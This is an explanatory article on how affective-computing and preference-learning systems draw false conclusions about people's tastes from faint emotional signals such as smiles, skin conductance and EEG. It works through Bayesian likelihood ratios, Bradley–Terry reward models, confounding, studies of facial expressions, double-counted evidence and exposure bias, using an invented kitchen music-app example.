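# Spurious inference from weak emotional signals in affective computing and preference learning

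## What emotional signals, preferences and spurious inference are

Affective computing is the part of computer science that deals with human emotion. Rosalind Picard of the MIT Media Laboratory founded the field, and *Affective Computing for HCI* (Picard, 1999) defines it as computing that "relates to, arises from, or deliberately influences emotion". Much of the work goes into software that reads faces, voices, skin, brain activity or text for signs of how a person feels. These measurable signs are called affective signals. Preference learning is a part of machine learning that trains a model to predict which of several options a person would choose or rate higher. The two fields meet wherever a product treats an emotional reaction as evidence of what somebody likes. A spurious inference is a conclusion about a person's taste that rests on chance, or on something other than the taste. Systems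 can make such inferences because emotional reactions are often faint and have many causes.

Suppose a music app has permission to use a phone's front camera, and the phone is propped up on a kitchen table while a listener cooks. Halfway through a song, the corners of her mouth lift slightly for about a second. The app classes the movement as a smile and records in her profile that she likes the song. The next day it plays her three more songs of the same kind. She may like the song, but she may also have been reacting to a joke a friend had just sent her.

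### Signal, emotion, cause and preference

The entry in the profile merges four separate things. The signal is what the camera and software measure, here a small movement of the mouth. The emotion is what the listener feels, if she feels anything. The cause is whatever produced that feeling. The preference is her lasting disposition to choose this song over others. The app measured only the signal and inferred the other three.

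The step from signal to emotion is already uncertain. Picard, in *Affective Computing*, the 1995 technical report that launched the field, distinguished a person's emotional state from its expression. Other people cannot observe the state directly, but they can guess at it from the expression, whether voluntary or not. Picard therefore wanted "recognizing emotions" to mean measuring behaviour that very probably corresponds to an underlying emotion. How probable that is depends on what else produces the same behaviour. Picard's example is heart rate, which also rises with exercise. The psychologist Richard Lazarus held that everything that changes with emotion also changes for other reasons, a claim that Picard reported and called unproven. Even if Lazarus was wrong, the music app still has a problem, because people also smile out of politeness or habit.

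People can misjudge what caused their feelings. Russell (2003), in *Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion*, used the term core affect for the simple, constant feeling of being well or badly off and energised or tired. Hormones, the time of day and a week's accumulated stress all affect it, but people cannot directly perceive these causal links. A person who is already cheerful may credit the cheer to whatever is in front of her and find it more pleasant than she otherwise would. Russell cites work by Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger in which the same feeling, triggered by stimuli people were not aware of, appeared as a mood in some circumstances and as liking for a drink in others. The listener's own account of her smile would be better evidence than the smile, but she could be mistaken too.

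Even if the song did cause the smile, she may not want to hear it again, since a silly lyric may be funny only once. People can also think well of something while feeling afraid or depressed. Russell's examples include a woman who is frightened by the film *Aliens* but enjoys it and would pay to see it again, and a depressed patient who grants that the sunset is beautiful but feels no better for it. Similarly, *Modeling User Preferences via Brain-Computer Interfacing* (2024), a research agenda for inferring tastes from brain signals, notes that people may attend to content because it is salient or outrageous, not because it interests them.

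### Valence, arousal and intensity

Psychologists commonly place a feeling on two scales. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant it is, and arousal is how activated the person is, from near sleep to frenzy. *Studying exercise-induced affect in older adults* gives an example of each combination: excitement is pleasant and high in arousal, calm is pleasant and low, anxiety is unpleasant and high, and sadness or lethargy is unpleasant and low. On Russell's map of the two scales, a feeling's intensity is its distance from the neutral centre.

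The distinction matters in practice because some instruments measure only one of the scales. Skin conductance, which rises as the palms sweat, follows arousal. It can rise with either delight or alarm, so an app cannot determine from skin conductance alone whether the listener is enjoying anything.

A signal's intensity is also different from its strength as evidence. A signal is weak when people without the preference are nearly as likely to show it as people who have it. The faint smile in the kitchen is probably weak in this sense, and so is a loud laugh if the listener is with friends who would have made her laugh during any song.

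### Asking and inferring

Explicit feedback is a judgement that a person gives on purpose, such as a star rating, a thumbs-up or a choice between two songs. Implicit feedback is a reaction or behaviour, such as a skip, a replay or a smile, from which somebody else infers a judgement. It is attractive because it takes no extra effort from the user. Picard described a focus-group participant who furrows his brow at the third line of a packaging label. He communicates his confusion without stopping, whereas a questionnaire has to interrupt him or wait until the end. Explicit feedback is also scarce. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users ever give a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

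What implicit feedback lacks is a clear "no". Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, put this in a short equation about users who copy a chatbot's answer:

Y = Y* × T

Here Y* is 1 if the user likes the answer and 0 if not, and T is 1 if she is disposed to act on her liking. Y is 1 if the log records a copy, which requires both Y* and T to be 1. If she doesn't copy the answer, she may have disliked it, or she may have liked it but had no reason to copy it, as is common in casual conversation. Software that counts every uncopied answer as a dislike therefore records many false negatives.

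A listener's smile is weaker evidence that she likes a song than her decision to copy it. The equation assumes that a recorded reaction always means liking, which is reasonable for copying but false for facial expressions. A listener can smile through a song she dislikes, and she can also love a song while keeping a blank face.

### Turning reactions into scores

Suppose the app compares two songs, A and B, and counts whichever drew the larger smile as the winner. The usual way to learn from pairs like this is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every option a score r and sets

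P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%.

Training starts from the recorded winners and adjusts the scores to make those results as probable as possible. In Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the recorded winner. If the winner's score was already 2 higher than the loser's, the penalty is about 0.13. If it was 2 lower, the penalty is about 2.13, and training raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's. In a modern system, a neural network computes r from a description of the item, so the model can also score songs the listener has never heard.

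Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 10 to every song's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, concludes that developers should judge such a model by its accuracy on unseen pairs, its calibration (whether things it rates 70% likely happen about 70% of the time) and what happens when they use it. It also says they should not read a raw score as an absolute amount of liking.

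When each reaction is to a single song rather than a choice between two, the model is a yes-or-no classifier. It puts the song's score, r, through the same curve, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−r)), and the penalty is −log p when the label is yes and −log(1 − p) when it is no. What p estimates depends on what the label records. If the label records smiles, a well-fitted p is the probability of a smile. An engineer who names that column "likes" is treating p as the probability of liking, which the mathematics does not justify.

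A reward model is a model of this kind whose scores developers use to train another model. In the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, they first fit the reward model to people's judgements. Then, as Wang and colleagues describe it, they adjust a language model to maximise the expected score of its responses, often with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The language model gets no direct feedback from people at this stage. If the kitchen app composed its own music and was trained to maximise predicted smiles, every mistake about what a smile means would become part of its training objective.

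### Noise and confounding

Whether a large number of weak signals can make up for their weakness depends on the kind of error in them.

Suppose a listener likes two songs equally, and the camera has a 30% chance of reporting a smile on any play of either one. After ten plays of each, a gap of 20 percentage points between the two smile rates is common. After a thousand plays of each, the typical gap is about 2 points. Random noise like this averages out because errors in opposite directions cancel, and the typical error falls with the square root of the number of plays.

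Now suppose she smiles on half of all plays when friends are in the room and on a fifth when she is alone, whatever the song. She has company for a third of her plays of song A and two thirds of her plays of song B, so the smile rate will settle at 30% for A and 40% for B. Company is a confounder, a third factor that affects the signal and is also tied to the option. More data does not remove the 10-point gap. After ten plays of each song, the gap is too small to distinguish from noise. After a thousand, it is nearly five times the typical chance error, and the app appears to have excellent evidence for a preference that does not exist. The app can correct for this by comparing the songs separately for plays with company and plays alone, where their smile rates are equal, but only if it has recorded who was in the room.

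*Preference Learning for Affective Modeling* (Yannakakis, 2009) describes experiments in which people play two versions of a game and say which felt, for example, more fun. Players who have no real preference but must pick one add noise to the data. If players also tend to favour the version they played second, the error is systematic. To check for this, each player tries the pair in both orders, and the researcher tests whether order affects the answers. Finding no significant effect is evidence that the remaining error is random with respect to order, but it does not rule out other confounders.

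### How the two fields met

The idea that a computer could learn a person's tastes from their feelings is as old as affective computing. Picard imagined a car's "digital disc jockey" that chose music to suit the driver's mood, and software that shopped for clothes after learning from many examples of what its owner liked and disliked, with the owner's emotional responses as feedback. Picard also saw the problem of identifying what caused a feeling, and wanted a film system to distinguish a viewer's sadness at the death of Bambi's mother from unhappiness at a garbled soundtrack.

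Three years later, Healey, Picard and Dabek (1998) presented a prototype in *A New Affect-Perceiving Interface and Its Application to Personalized Music Selection*. It was a wearable computer meant to learn its wearer's preferences from emotional signals, so that she would not have to keep choosing from a menu. *The Affective DJ*, their account of the music application, describes how the program averaged the wearer's skin conductance over the last 30 seconds of each song and compared it with the average from the end of the previous song. From a session of ten songs in random order, it learned which ones raised the signal and which lowered it, then built an "energizing" and a "relaxing" playlist.

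The informal test had four participants, and a wrongly connected sensor spoiled one participant's recording. Skin conductance correlated with how exciting people found a song, and with whether it came from a pool of alternative rock or one of mostly classical music. The relaxing list lowered conductance every time, but the energizing list did not always raise it, possibly because the best match was often a repeat, which two people found annoying. Participants also rated how much they liked each song, from 1 for hate to 7 for love, but the write-up gives no correlation between skin conductance and those ratings. The prototype provided evidence, from very few people, that a wearable could track arousal, but did not establish whether the signal was related to liking.

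Yannakakis introduced preference learning proper. After playing each pair of game versions, the player chose one of four answers: the first felt more fun (or more frustrating, or more relaxing), the second did, both did equally, or neither did. The model took heart activity, skin conductance, breathing and in-game behaviour as inputs and learned to produce scores whose order matched the player's answers. An "emotional preference" in this work is a report of which version produced more of some feeling, so a player can "prefer" the more frustrating version without wanting to play it. This usage persists in *PREFAB*, where Moon, Choi and colleagues (2026) train a preference-learning model to predict whether one moment of a game was more arousing than another, with a third answer for "equal", on the view that people judge their feelings by comparison and not on an absolute scale.

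Both projects use the person's own report as the label and predict it from the other measurements, so a useless measurement will show up as poor predictions. The kitchen app lacks this check because it uses the smile as the label and never asks the listener anything.

Chang and colleagues kept that protection in their study of chatbots. They recorded mouse movements and webcam estimates of gaze from 59 online workers who read chatbot answers and said which they preferred. Reward models that used only the text picked the preferred answer of a pair about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%. The gain suggests that implicit signals carry some usable information, but there are two reasons to treat the figure with caution. Chang and colleagues selected the 50 most useful features on the full data set before testing on parts of it, which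 tends to inflate results. They also found that part of the mouse signal came from scrolling, since readers have to move the pointer into a long answer to scroll through it. They expect future assistants to use facial expressions and hand gestures as well, which would make chatbots similar to the kitchen app.

### The order of the tasks

A team building such an app faces its problems in a roughly natural order. Before training anything, it has to judge how strongly a smile indicates a preference. It then needs to understand how training uses that evidence, since a model fitted to many people's faint smiles will apply one pattern to all of them. The team can then test whether chance alone would have produced the pattern. It can also test for a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the available data but isn't what the model is meant to detect. For example, the model may have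 learned to recognise one cheerful listener or one song. Training also has to allow for reactions being noisy and differing from person to person. The consequences grow when a company uses reactions, such as emoji, as a product's training target. Finally, the team has to choose between acting on an inference about an individual listener and abstaining, which means declining to draw or use the conclusion because the evidence is too thin. Even a model that is accurate on average can over-infer about her, which means making a claim that goes beyond its evidence.

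## Judging how much a weak signal says about a preference

Before training anything, the team behind the kitchen app can use Bayes' theorem to work out how strongly one smile suggests that a listener likes a song. The team needs three numbers: the share of songs she likes, how often she smiles during those songs, and how often she smiles during the rest. The figures in this example are invented.

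Suppose she likes 20% of the songs the app plays. A faint smile appears during 30% of the songs she likes and 20% of the others. Out of 100 songs, she smiles at 6 of the 20 she likes and 16 of the 80 she doesn't, so

P(likes the song | smile) = (0.20 × 0.30) / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.20) = 0.06 / 0.22 ≈ 27%

One smile raises the probability that a person likes an item from 20% to 27%, so an app that records a "like" after every smile will be wrong about 73% of the time. A straight face is even weaker evidence, since it only lowers the probability from 20% to 18%.

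Statisticians call the ratio of the two smile rates the likelihood ratio. Here it is 30/20, or 1.5. The odds that she likes a song start at 1 to 4, and a smile multiplies them by 1.5. A signal would need a ratio of 4 to make the odds even. A rare signal can reach that ratio more easily than a common one. If she sings along to 6% of the songs she likes and 1% of the others, the ratio is 6, and hearing her sing raises the probability to 60%, though the app won't hear it often. Many faint smiles together can also be useful evidence, provided their errors are independent.

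A ratio of 1.5 does not have to mean that the camera is bad at reading faces. Suppose the listener feels pleasure during 60% of the songs she likes and 20% of the others, and that she smiles 40% of the time when she is pleased and 15% of the time when she isn't, whatever is playing. These figures produce exactly the smile rates above:

- Songs she likes: 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.30
- Other songs: 0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.20

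The smile has a likelihood ratio of almost 2.7 as evidence of pleasure but only 1.5 as evidence that she likes the song, because other things also please her and she doesn't always feel pleasure when she hears a song she likes. Even a perfect detector of pleasure would raise the probability that she likes the song to only 43%. The team therefore needs evidence about every step from facial expression to preference, but most of the published evidence is about the first step, from expression to emotion.

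### From the face to the feeling

*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) summarises a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. The meta-analysis covered six emotions and the facial configuration psychologists have traditionally expected for each, such as a smile for happiness or a scowl for anger. On average, the correlation between the expected configuration and a measure of the emotion was 0.31, and the configuration appeared in 22% of instances of the emotion. The published version of the meta-analysis, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021), reports almost the same averages, 0.30 and 23%. The percentage falls to 13% when only complete expressions count. Durán and Fernández-Dols conclude that the six emotions do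 not reliably co-occur with their predicted faces.

In *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) draw the opposite conclusion from the same data. They point out that the association is up to 1.5 times the size of the average effect in social psychology. They also argue that it would have been larger if the meta-analysis had not left out some relevant studies, including ones that compared the same person at different moments.

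The two sides are using "reliably" in different senses. Witkower and colleagues are right that the association is real, and large by the standards of their field. But a correlation of 0.31 accounts for only about 10% of the variance, which is poor support for a judgement about one person at one moment. The 22% rate isn't enough for the app to infer an emotion from a face either, because the inference also depends on how often the face appears without the emotion. If the expected face appears in 2% of those moments, the likelihood ratio is 11 and the face is strong evidence, but if it appears in 18% of them, the ratio is only 1.2.

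Le Mau and colleagues measured how often actors scowled when portraying anger and how often they scowled otherwise. They used 604 photographs of professional actors performing detailed scenarios, such as a biker leaving a bar just as a Porsche backs into his Harley. Volunteers rated the emotions in the written scenarios without seeing the faces, and three experts coded the facial muscles in the photographs. The actors scowled in about 30% of the anger scenarios, and about half of all scowls occurred in scenarios that weren't about anger. Since anger accounted for 128 of the 604 scenarios, a scowl raised the probability of anger from 21% to roughly 50%, a likelihood ratio of nearly 4. That is useful evidence, but in a setting where people are angry only 2% of the time, the same ratio would raise the probability to just 7%.

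Smiles were ambiguous too. One group of similar poses, with raised cheeks and lifted lip corners, came from scenarios that the volunteers had classed as happiness, interest, pride and surprise.

Using only strong emotional moments may not avoid the problem. When Le Mau and colleagues kept only the 444 most intense scenarios, the expected faces were no more common, and the average false-positive rate (the share of matching faces that belonged to some other emotion) rose from 58% to 77%. This may be because intense scenarios tended to evoke several emotions at once. These results come from still photographs of skilled actors portraying emotions, so the exact rates may not carry over to people who are actually feeling something.

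Supporters of the basic-emotion view, who hold that certain emotions evolved with characteristic expressions, explain the variation by saying that an emotion produces its expression but other influences then alter it. These influences include display rules (learned norms about what to show and when), deliberate self-control, differences in facial muscles and measurement error. Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, reviewed 21 articles and found that the way people produce these expressions is largely universal, with cultural variations. In one experiment they cover, Japanese and American students watched stressful videos. When a high-status experimenter was in the room, the Japanese students masked their feelings with a smile, while the Americans kept the same expressions as before.

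This explanation may well be correct, but most of it doesn't help the app. A smile that covers distress is misleading whichever theory of emotion is true, and the app can allow for it only if it has data on who else is present. A better instrument would remove measurement error, but not this problem.

### How much measurement error can explain

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman published a formula for how random error weakens a correlation, an effect called attenuation:

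r(observed) = r(true) × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Reliability is the share of a measure's variance that is not random error. Suppose the true correlation between feelings and facial expressions is 0.60, the coding of faces has a reliability of 0.70, and people's reports of their feelings have a reliability of 0.50. Researchers would then observe a correlation of about 0.35, which is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities (0.60 × √(0.70 × 0.50)). With the same hypothetical reliabilities, an observed correlation of 0.31 would imply a true correlation of about 0.52.

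The true link could therefore be considerably stronger than the measured 0.31, but it is unlikely to be perfect. Measurement error would reduce a perfect link to 0.31 only if the two reliabilities multiplied to about 0.10. If each were 0.31, for example, more than two thirds of the variation in both measures would be noise.

The corrected correlation is also easy to misuse. It describes the relationship between error-free quantities, but the app has only noisy measurements from a phone camera. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If some participants smile at everything and rate everything highly out of politeness, that habit can raise the observed correlation instead of lowering it.

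Unreliable labels can make models look worse than they are. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines models that take both images and text, using 2,500 computer-generated portraits. Four psychology experts had rated each portrait for 40 emotions but agreed little on most of them, so no model could match all four. Changing how the researchers read the models' answers was also enough to move the models from below the experts' level of agreement to above it.

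### Faint expressions

People find faint expressions much harder to read than strong ones. In *Gender and Emotion Recognition with Implicit User Signals*, Bilalpur, Kia and colleagues (2017) blended photographs of neutral faces with photographs of the same people posing six emotions, to vary the intensity of the expressions. The 28 viewers recognised 78.7% of the expressions at 55–100% intensity and 49.1% of those at 25–50%. They chose among seven answers, so guessing would be right about 14% of the time.

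The second figure probably overstates how well people read faint expressions in daily life. Bilalpur and colleagues left out expressions below 25% intensity because viewers struggled with them. Their photographs also came from the Radboud Faces Database, whose makers told people which facial muscles to move. According to *Faking It Isn’t Making It*, an article on problems with common face collections, sets like this typically contain exaggerated and uniform expressions. Even at half strength, an exaggerated pose is still a clear example of its type, which the listener's smile over the chopping board may not be.

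Software also tends to default to "neutral". *Multimodal Biometric Framework for Evaluating Emotional Impact of Chromatic Manipulation*, a study of film viewers, cites this bias in the commercial program AFFDEX and does not treat weak facial results as evidence that the viewers felt nothing. In *Event-Level Emotion Recognition in the Wild Using Deep Facial Expression Analysis*, Semerikov and Shamoi (2026) analyzed 1,658 photographs from a climbing event with a classifier that had 75% accuracy on a standard test. Its average probability for "neutral" was between 0.50 and 0.58 in every part of the event. They say that the neutral label is typical when the model is uncertain or the face lacks distinctive cues, but also conclude that the event had a generally neutral, mildly positive atmosphere. Without any record of how the climbers felt, the data can't show whether they were calm or the classifier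 was uncertain.

The opposite error also occurs, and it can affect particular groups. *Faces or Models?* (2026) compares how well people and models recognize emotions in younger and older faces. Human raters were 85% accurate on young faces and 76% accurate on older ones. On neutral faces alone, the accuracy gap between age groups was 11.3 percentage points for people, 9.7 for models based on one dataset (RAF-DB) and 60.7 for models based on another (AffectNet-7). A music app that used one of the AffectNet-7 models could repeatedly mistake a 70-year-old's resting face for an emotional one.

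Micro-expressions, the faintest signals that researchers study, are involuntary facial movements of half a second or less that occur when people try to suppress an expression. *MEGC2026* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) set a public challenge on them and tested two small vision-language models, of 3 and 4 billion parameters, as baselines. The models had to sort 24 clips into positive, negative and surprise. In three of four set-ups their average recall was 33%, which is what a model gets by always giving the same answer. The best set-up reached 42%. On six specific emotions, the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and runs from 0 to 1, stayed below 0.08. These are small models and very few clips, so the results don't show what the strongest systems of late 2026 can do. Training on examples improved the wording of the answers more clearly than their accuracy, so a fluent description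 of a fleeting expression is poor evidence that the model detected it.

Pointing a model at the right part of the face is not an easy fix either. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) reports that adding circles, motion heatmaps or tracked points on the lips and eyebrows to the video always lowered the F1 score of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, from its baseline of 0.24.

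### From the feeling to its cause

Human observers use context as well as faces. Le Mau and colleagues asked another group of volunteers to judge the actors' photographs together with the scenarios. Those judgements had a median correlation of 0.84 with ratings of the scenario alone and 0.66 with ratings of the face alone.

People rely more on the situation to judge someone's emotion when the facial expression is faint. In *Salience Adjustment for Context-Based Emotion Recognition*, Han and Gratch (2025) used 100 videos of people learning the result of a round in a game where each player could share a prize or try to steal it. Observers saw only the face, only a description of what had happened, or both. For the most expressive third of the videos, 82% of the judgements made with both were closer to the face-only judgement than to the description-only one. For the least expressive third,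 the judgements were evenly split between the two.

Han and Gratch turned this into a rule for combining the two sources:

P(emotion | face, situation) ∝ P(emotion | face)^w × P(emotion | situation)^(1−w) / P(emotion)

The weight w rises from 0.5 for the least expressive faces to 1 for the most expressive. When Han and Gratch applied the rule to human judgements of valence, its predictions correlated 0.87 with what observers concluded from face and situation together, compared with 0.74 without the weight. The rule also reduced the errors of automatic systems, although the correlation for one of them fell from 0.65 to 0.62. All these tests used observers' perceptions as the target, and those can differ from what the player felt. The finding is still a problem for the kitchen app, because people rely heavily on the situation when they interpret a faint smile, and the app's only information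 about the situation is which song is playing.

Timing makes it even harder to identify what caused a reaction. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) note in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* that people react after a variable delay and sometimes react before the event, in anticipation. A smile ten seconds into a song could be a response to its opening, to the chorus the listener knows is coming, or to the end of the previous track.

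### Where faces do carry usable information

Cui and colleagues nevertheless found that a program could learn from faces. In their experiment, 17 people watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The taxi earned 6 points for collecting a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The observers' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, so the researchers knew which events each observer wanted. The researchers told the observers only that they were recording reactions for research.

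Before Cui and colleagues built a model, six of them tried the task. With the objects disguised, they watched the observers' faces and ranked the three kinds of object by value. The rankings were scored with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect order, −1 for a reversed one and 0 on average for guessing. The six averaged 0.21, equivalent to putting about 60% of pairs in the right order. One reached 0.57, and another did worse than chance. The test is easy to run, and the kitchen team could do its own version by asking colleagues to guess from silent video which songs a listener had rated highly. If none of them can, the team should have a good reason before expecting that a model will.

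The researchers then trained a neural network to predict the value of an event directly from a short window of facial and head movements, so its success did not depend on any theory about which expression goes with which emotion. On recordings held back from training, it ranked the objects better than chance (p = 0.0024). In a live test with ten new people, the taxi revised its estimate of each object's value as it drove. It earned more than a randomly driving taxi with nine of the ten, and with seven it ended up favouring values that lead to the best driving.

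Cui and colleagues also applied the network to a different task, sorting cans for recycling with a robot. They averaged the network's scores over observers whose reactions to the taxi had helped train it. The resulting ranking of eight robot recordings had a tau of 0.70 (p = 0.034).

The samples are small, but the tests agree, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke. The design also removed most of the difficulties of inferring a preference from a feeling. Payment determined what the observers wanted, and they sat in an isolated room with little else to react to. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that people outside a laboratory are usually busy with their own tasks, so a system would first have to determine whether they were reacting to it at all.

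*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) describes a much larger study, conducted among families and friends at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam. The researchers recruited 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 to train a program to play a version of Super Mario, and kept the data from 498. Visitors pressed one key to reward the program and another to punish it. The researchers told some of them that their facial expressions would also train it, although only the keys did. Some also saw a leaderboard comparing their program with those of others in their group.

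A neural network then predicted which key the person had pressed from two seconds of video around each key press. Li and colleagues tested it only on people whose videos were not in its training data. Random guessing was about 50% accurate. The last two columns of the table, calculated from their accuracy figures, show how strong the evidence from a "positive" prediction would be, on the same scale as the smile example.

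| Condition | Accuracy | Likelihood ratio of a "positive" prediction | A 20% probability becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys only | 66% | 2.0 | 33% |
| Told to use their faces | 70% | 2.4 | 38% |
| Leaderboard | 73% | 2.5 | 38% |
| Both | 78% | 3.2 | 44% |

These ratios are better than the invented 1.5, and the network achieved them with strangers. Faces clearly carried information about approval, even when nobody had asked for expressions. But the best results came from people who were competing and had been encouraged to act, which makes their expressions closer to deliberate feedback. Each clip also showed a visitor who had just judged the program, so the network never had to distinguish those reactions from unrelated ones, such as a visitor laughing at her brother.

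Predictions that were more accurate than chance were not always useful for training. Li and colleagues reran the training with the network's predictions in place of the real key presses. In three conditions, the program did only slightly better than with random feedback. In the condition with both instructions and a leaderboard, it reached a game score of around 10, compared with around 20 with the true sequence of rewards and punishments. They did not test this live, partly because people might smile for reasons unrelated to the program.

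### Brain responses to faces that nobody selected

The studies so far compare a signal with a preference the researchers knew. Davis, Spapé and Ruotsalo (*Contradicted by the Brain*, 2022) go further and claim that a signal can contain information about preferences people do not report. If so, a mismatch between the listener's smile and her rating does not necessarily show that the smile is poor evidence of her preference.

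Thirty-one volunteers had their electrical brain activity (EEG) recorded while they viewed 240 computer-generated faces, two per second, and counted the ones they found attractive. After each batch of 60, they picked out those faces from a page of small images. A classifier trained separately for each person predicted these stated preferences better than chance for 28 of the 31. The average AUC was 0.70 in the article's text and 0.66 in a figure caption. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

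Davis and colleagues then took the faces each volunteer had never selected and divided them by their popularity with the whole group. Six volunteers had too few usable faces. For 13 of the other 25, a classifier could tell from brain activity whether an unselected face was in the group's top or bottom third. The average AUC across all 25 was 0.60. Davis and colleagues describe this as brain responses contradicting what people said.

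Chance is a poor explanation for the result, because at the usual 5% threshold it would produce only about one success in 25. The recordings almost certainly contained something related to popularity, but it is much less clear that this was a hidden preference.

The label is one reason for doubt. Davis and colleagues write of participants "explicitly denying any attraction", but the participants only left a small image unselected. Someone who finds a face fairly attractive, but not enough to select it, gives the same answer as someone who finds it ugly. Participants probably come close to selecting popular faces more often, and a stronger response to a face they almost selected doesn't contradict their answer.

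The task itself may also have produced the response. Participants were searching for attractive faces, and researchers associate this brain response with attention and relevance to a task. A face that resembles what a person is looking for can attract her attention before she rejects it. The recordings give this explanation some support. Activity at an electrode near the front of the head differed between selected and unselected faces, but among unselected faces, activity varied with popularity only at the electrode further back. If the response to popular unselected faces were simply a weaker form of ordinary liking, it might have appeared at both electrodes.

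Popular faces also have visible features in common. Davis and colleagues observe that their classifiers were less likely to rate older-looking faces as highly preferred, so part of the signal could be a response to apparent age. They suggest two further possibilities: a participant may recognise that a face is attractive but "not my type", or may have absorbed the group's standards without sharing them. The test design is also a concern, because participants saw each face up to six times and the test seems to have held out single viewings. A classifier could then learn the response to a particular face and recognise that response on a later viewing.

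A follow-up experiment could separate these explanations by showing each participant pairs of faces she had never selected and asking her to choose between them. If the brain signal reflects her own preferences, it should predict her choices better than the faces' popularity does. If it adds no information beyond popularity, a recommender doesn't need the electrodes, because it can get the same information from other people's votes.

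## How a model turns weak signals into preferences and applies them to everyone

Even if the kitchen team correctly measures the evidence in a single smile, training can turn it into a false pattern. Training combines thousands of reactions, and the result depends on how the team counts them, labels them and shares them between listeners. False patterns commonly arise in five ways, and one product can contain all of them.

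### Counting one cause several times

In the earlier example, a smile multiplied the odds that the listener likes a song by 1.5 and raised the probability from 20% to 27%. Suppose she now plays one song five times in a row while cooking, and the camera records a smile each time. If the smiles are independent, the app can multiply by 1.5 five times:

odds = 1/4 × 1.5⁵ ≈ 1.9, which is a probability of about 65%

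The smiles are independent if, among songs she likes, a smile on one play doesn't make a smile on the next more likely, and the same holds among songs she doesn't like. They aren't independent if she was on the phone to a friend the whole time, because one funny conversation could produce all five smiles. If smiles always came in batches like this, five would be no stronger evidence than one, and the probability would stay at 27%. If the call were known to have caused the smiles, the app should ignore them and return the probability to 20%.

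Smiles on the same evening are usually only partly dependent on each other. Suppose a quarter of her evenings are cheerful for reasons unrelated to music. On those evenings she smiles during 75% of plays of songs she likes and 65% of plays of other songs. On the remaining evenings, the rates are 15% and 5%. The averages are still 30% and 20%, so after one smile the probability that she likes the song is still 27%. But five smiles in one evening now raise it to only 34%, because a long run of smiles mostly indicates a cheerful evening.

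*ANCHOR* (2026), which describes a way to get reliable probabilities from language models, proves that pieces of evidence that favour the same conclusion and share a hidden cause are correlated, and that treating them as independent can produce overconfident probabilities. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) illustrates the mistake with Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. Two different papers that relied on the same wire report would be better evidence than two copies of one paper, but weaker evidence than two independent reports.

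The same thing can happen across sensors, since a smile on camera, a laugh on the microphone and a laughing emoji may all come from one joke. *Induction of Selective Bayesian Classifiers* (2013) shows that adding an exact copy of a feature doubles its influence in naive Bayes, a simple classifier that multiplies evidence as the app does. Naive Bayes still works well on many data sets with strong dependencies between features, partly because an exaggerated probability can still be on the right side of 50%. In the kitchen, the app calculates 65% when the correct figure is 34%, which puts it on the wrong side.

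A model that fits all its weights together can learn that two sensors duplicate each other, but standard training still counts every play as a separate example. Frequent long runs of smiles are one warning sign that the smiles are not independent. If they were, the listener would smile on all five of five plays less than 0.1% of the time. With the cheerful evenings, she does so about 3.5% of the time.

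### Labelling silence as dislike

Counting every play without a smile as a dislike creates false negatives, as happened with the uncopied chatbot answers. In the example of 100 songs, this would mislabel 14 of the 20 songs the listener likes.

The labels are even more misleading when the app has fewer chances to record reactions to some songs than to others. It records a smile only if it plays the song, the camera sees her face, and she smiles. Suppose she smiles during 30% of plays of each of two songs. One usually plays in the kitchen, and the camera sees her face during 80% of its plays. The other usually plays on walks, with the phone in her pocket, and the camera sees her face during only 20%. The app records smiles on 24% of plays for the kitchen song and 6% for the walking song, so the model learns a strong preference for the kitchen song that she doesn't have.

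Researchers on recommender systems call this exposure bias. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that ordinary training on logged reactions implicitly assumes the system showed every item to every user. *Retrievable but Unencountered* (2026) applies the same reasoning to academic ebooks. A library can't conclude that nobody wants a book if readers never came across it. The bias can also reinforce itself. If the app plays a low-scoring song less often, the song has fewer chances to get the smiles that would raise its score.

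The usual remedy is to divide each recorded reaction by the probability of observing it. In the example, 24% divided by 0.8 and 6% divided by 0.2 both give the correct 30%. The method becomes unstable when that probability is very small. If the camera recorded the listener during only 2% of plays, each recorded smile would count as 50, and one chance smile could greatly change the song's score. *Correct and Weight* (2026) instead adjusts training for the share of unobserved items that people probably like.

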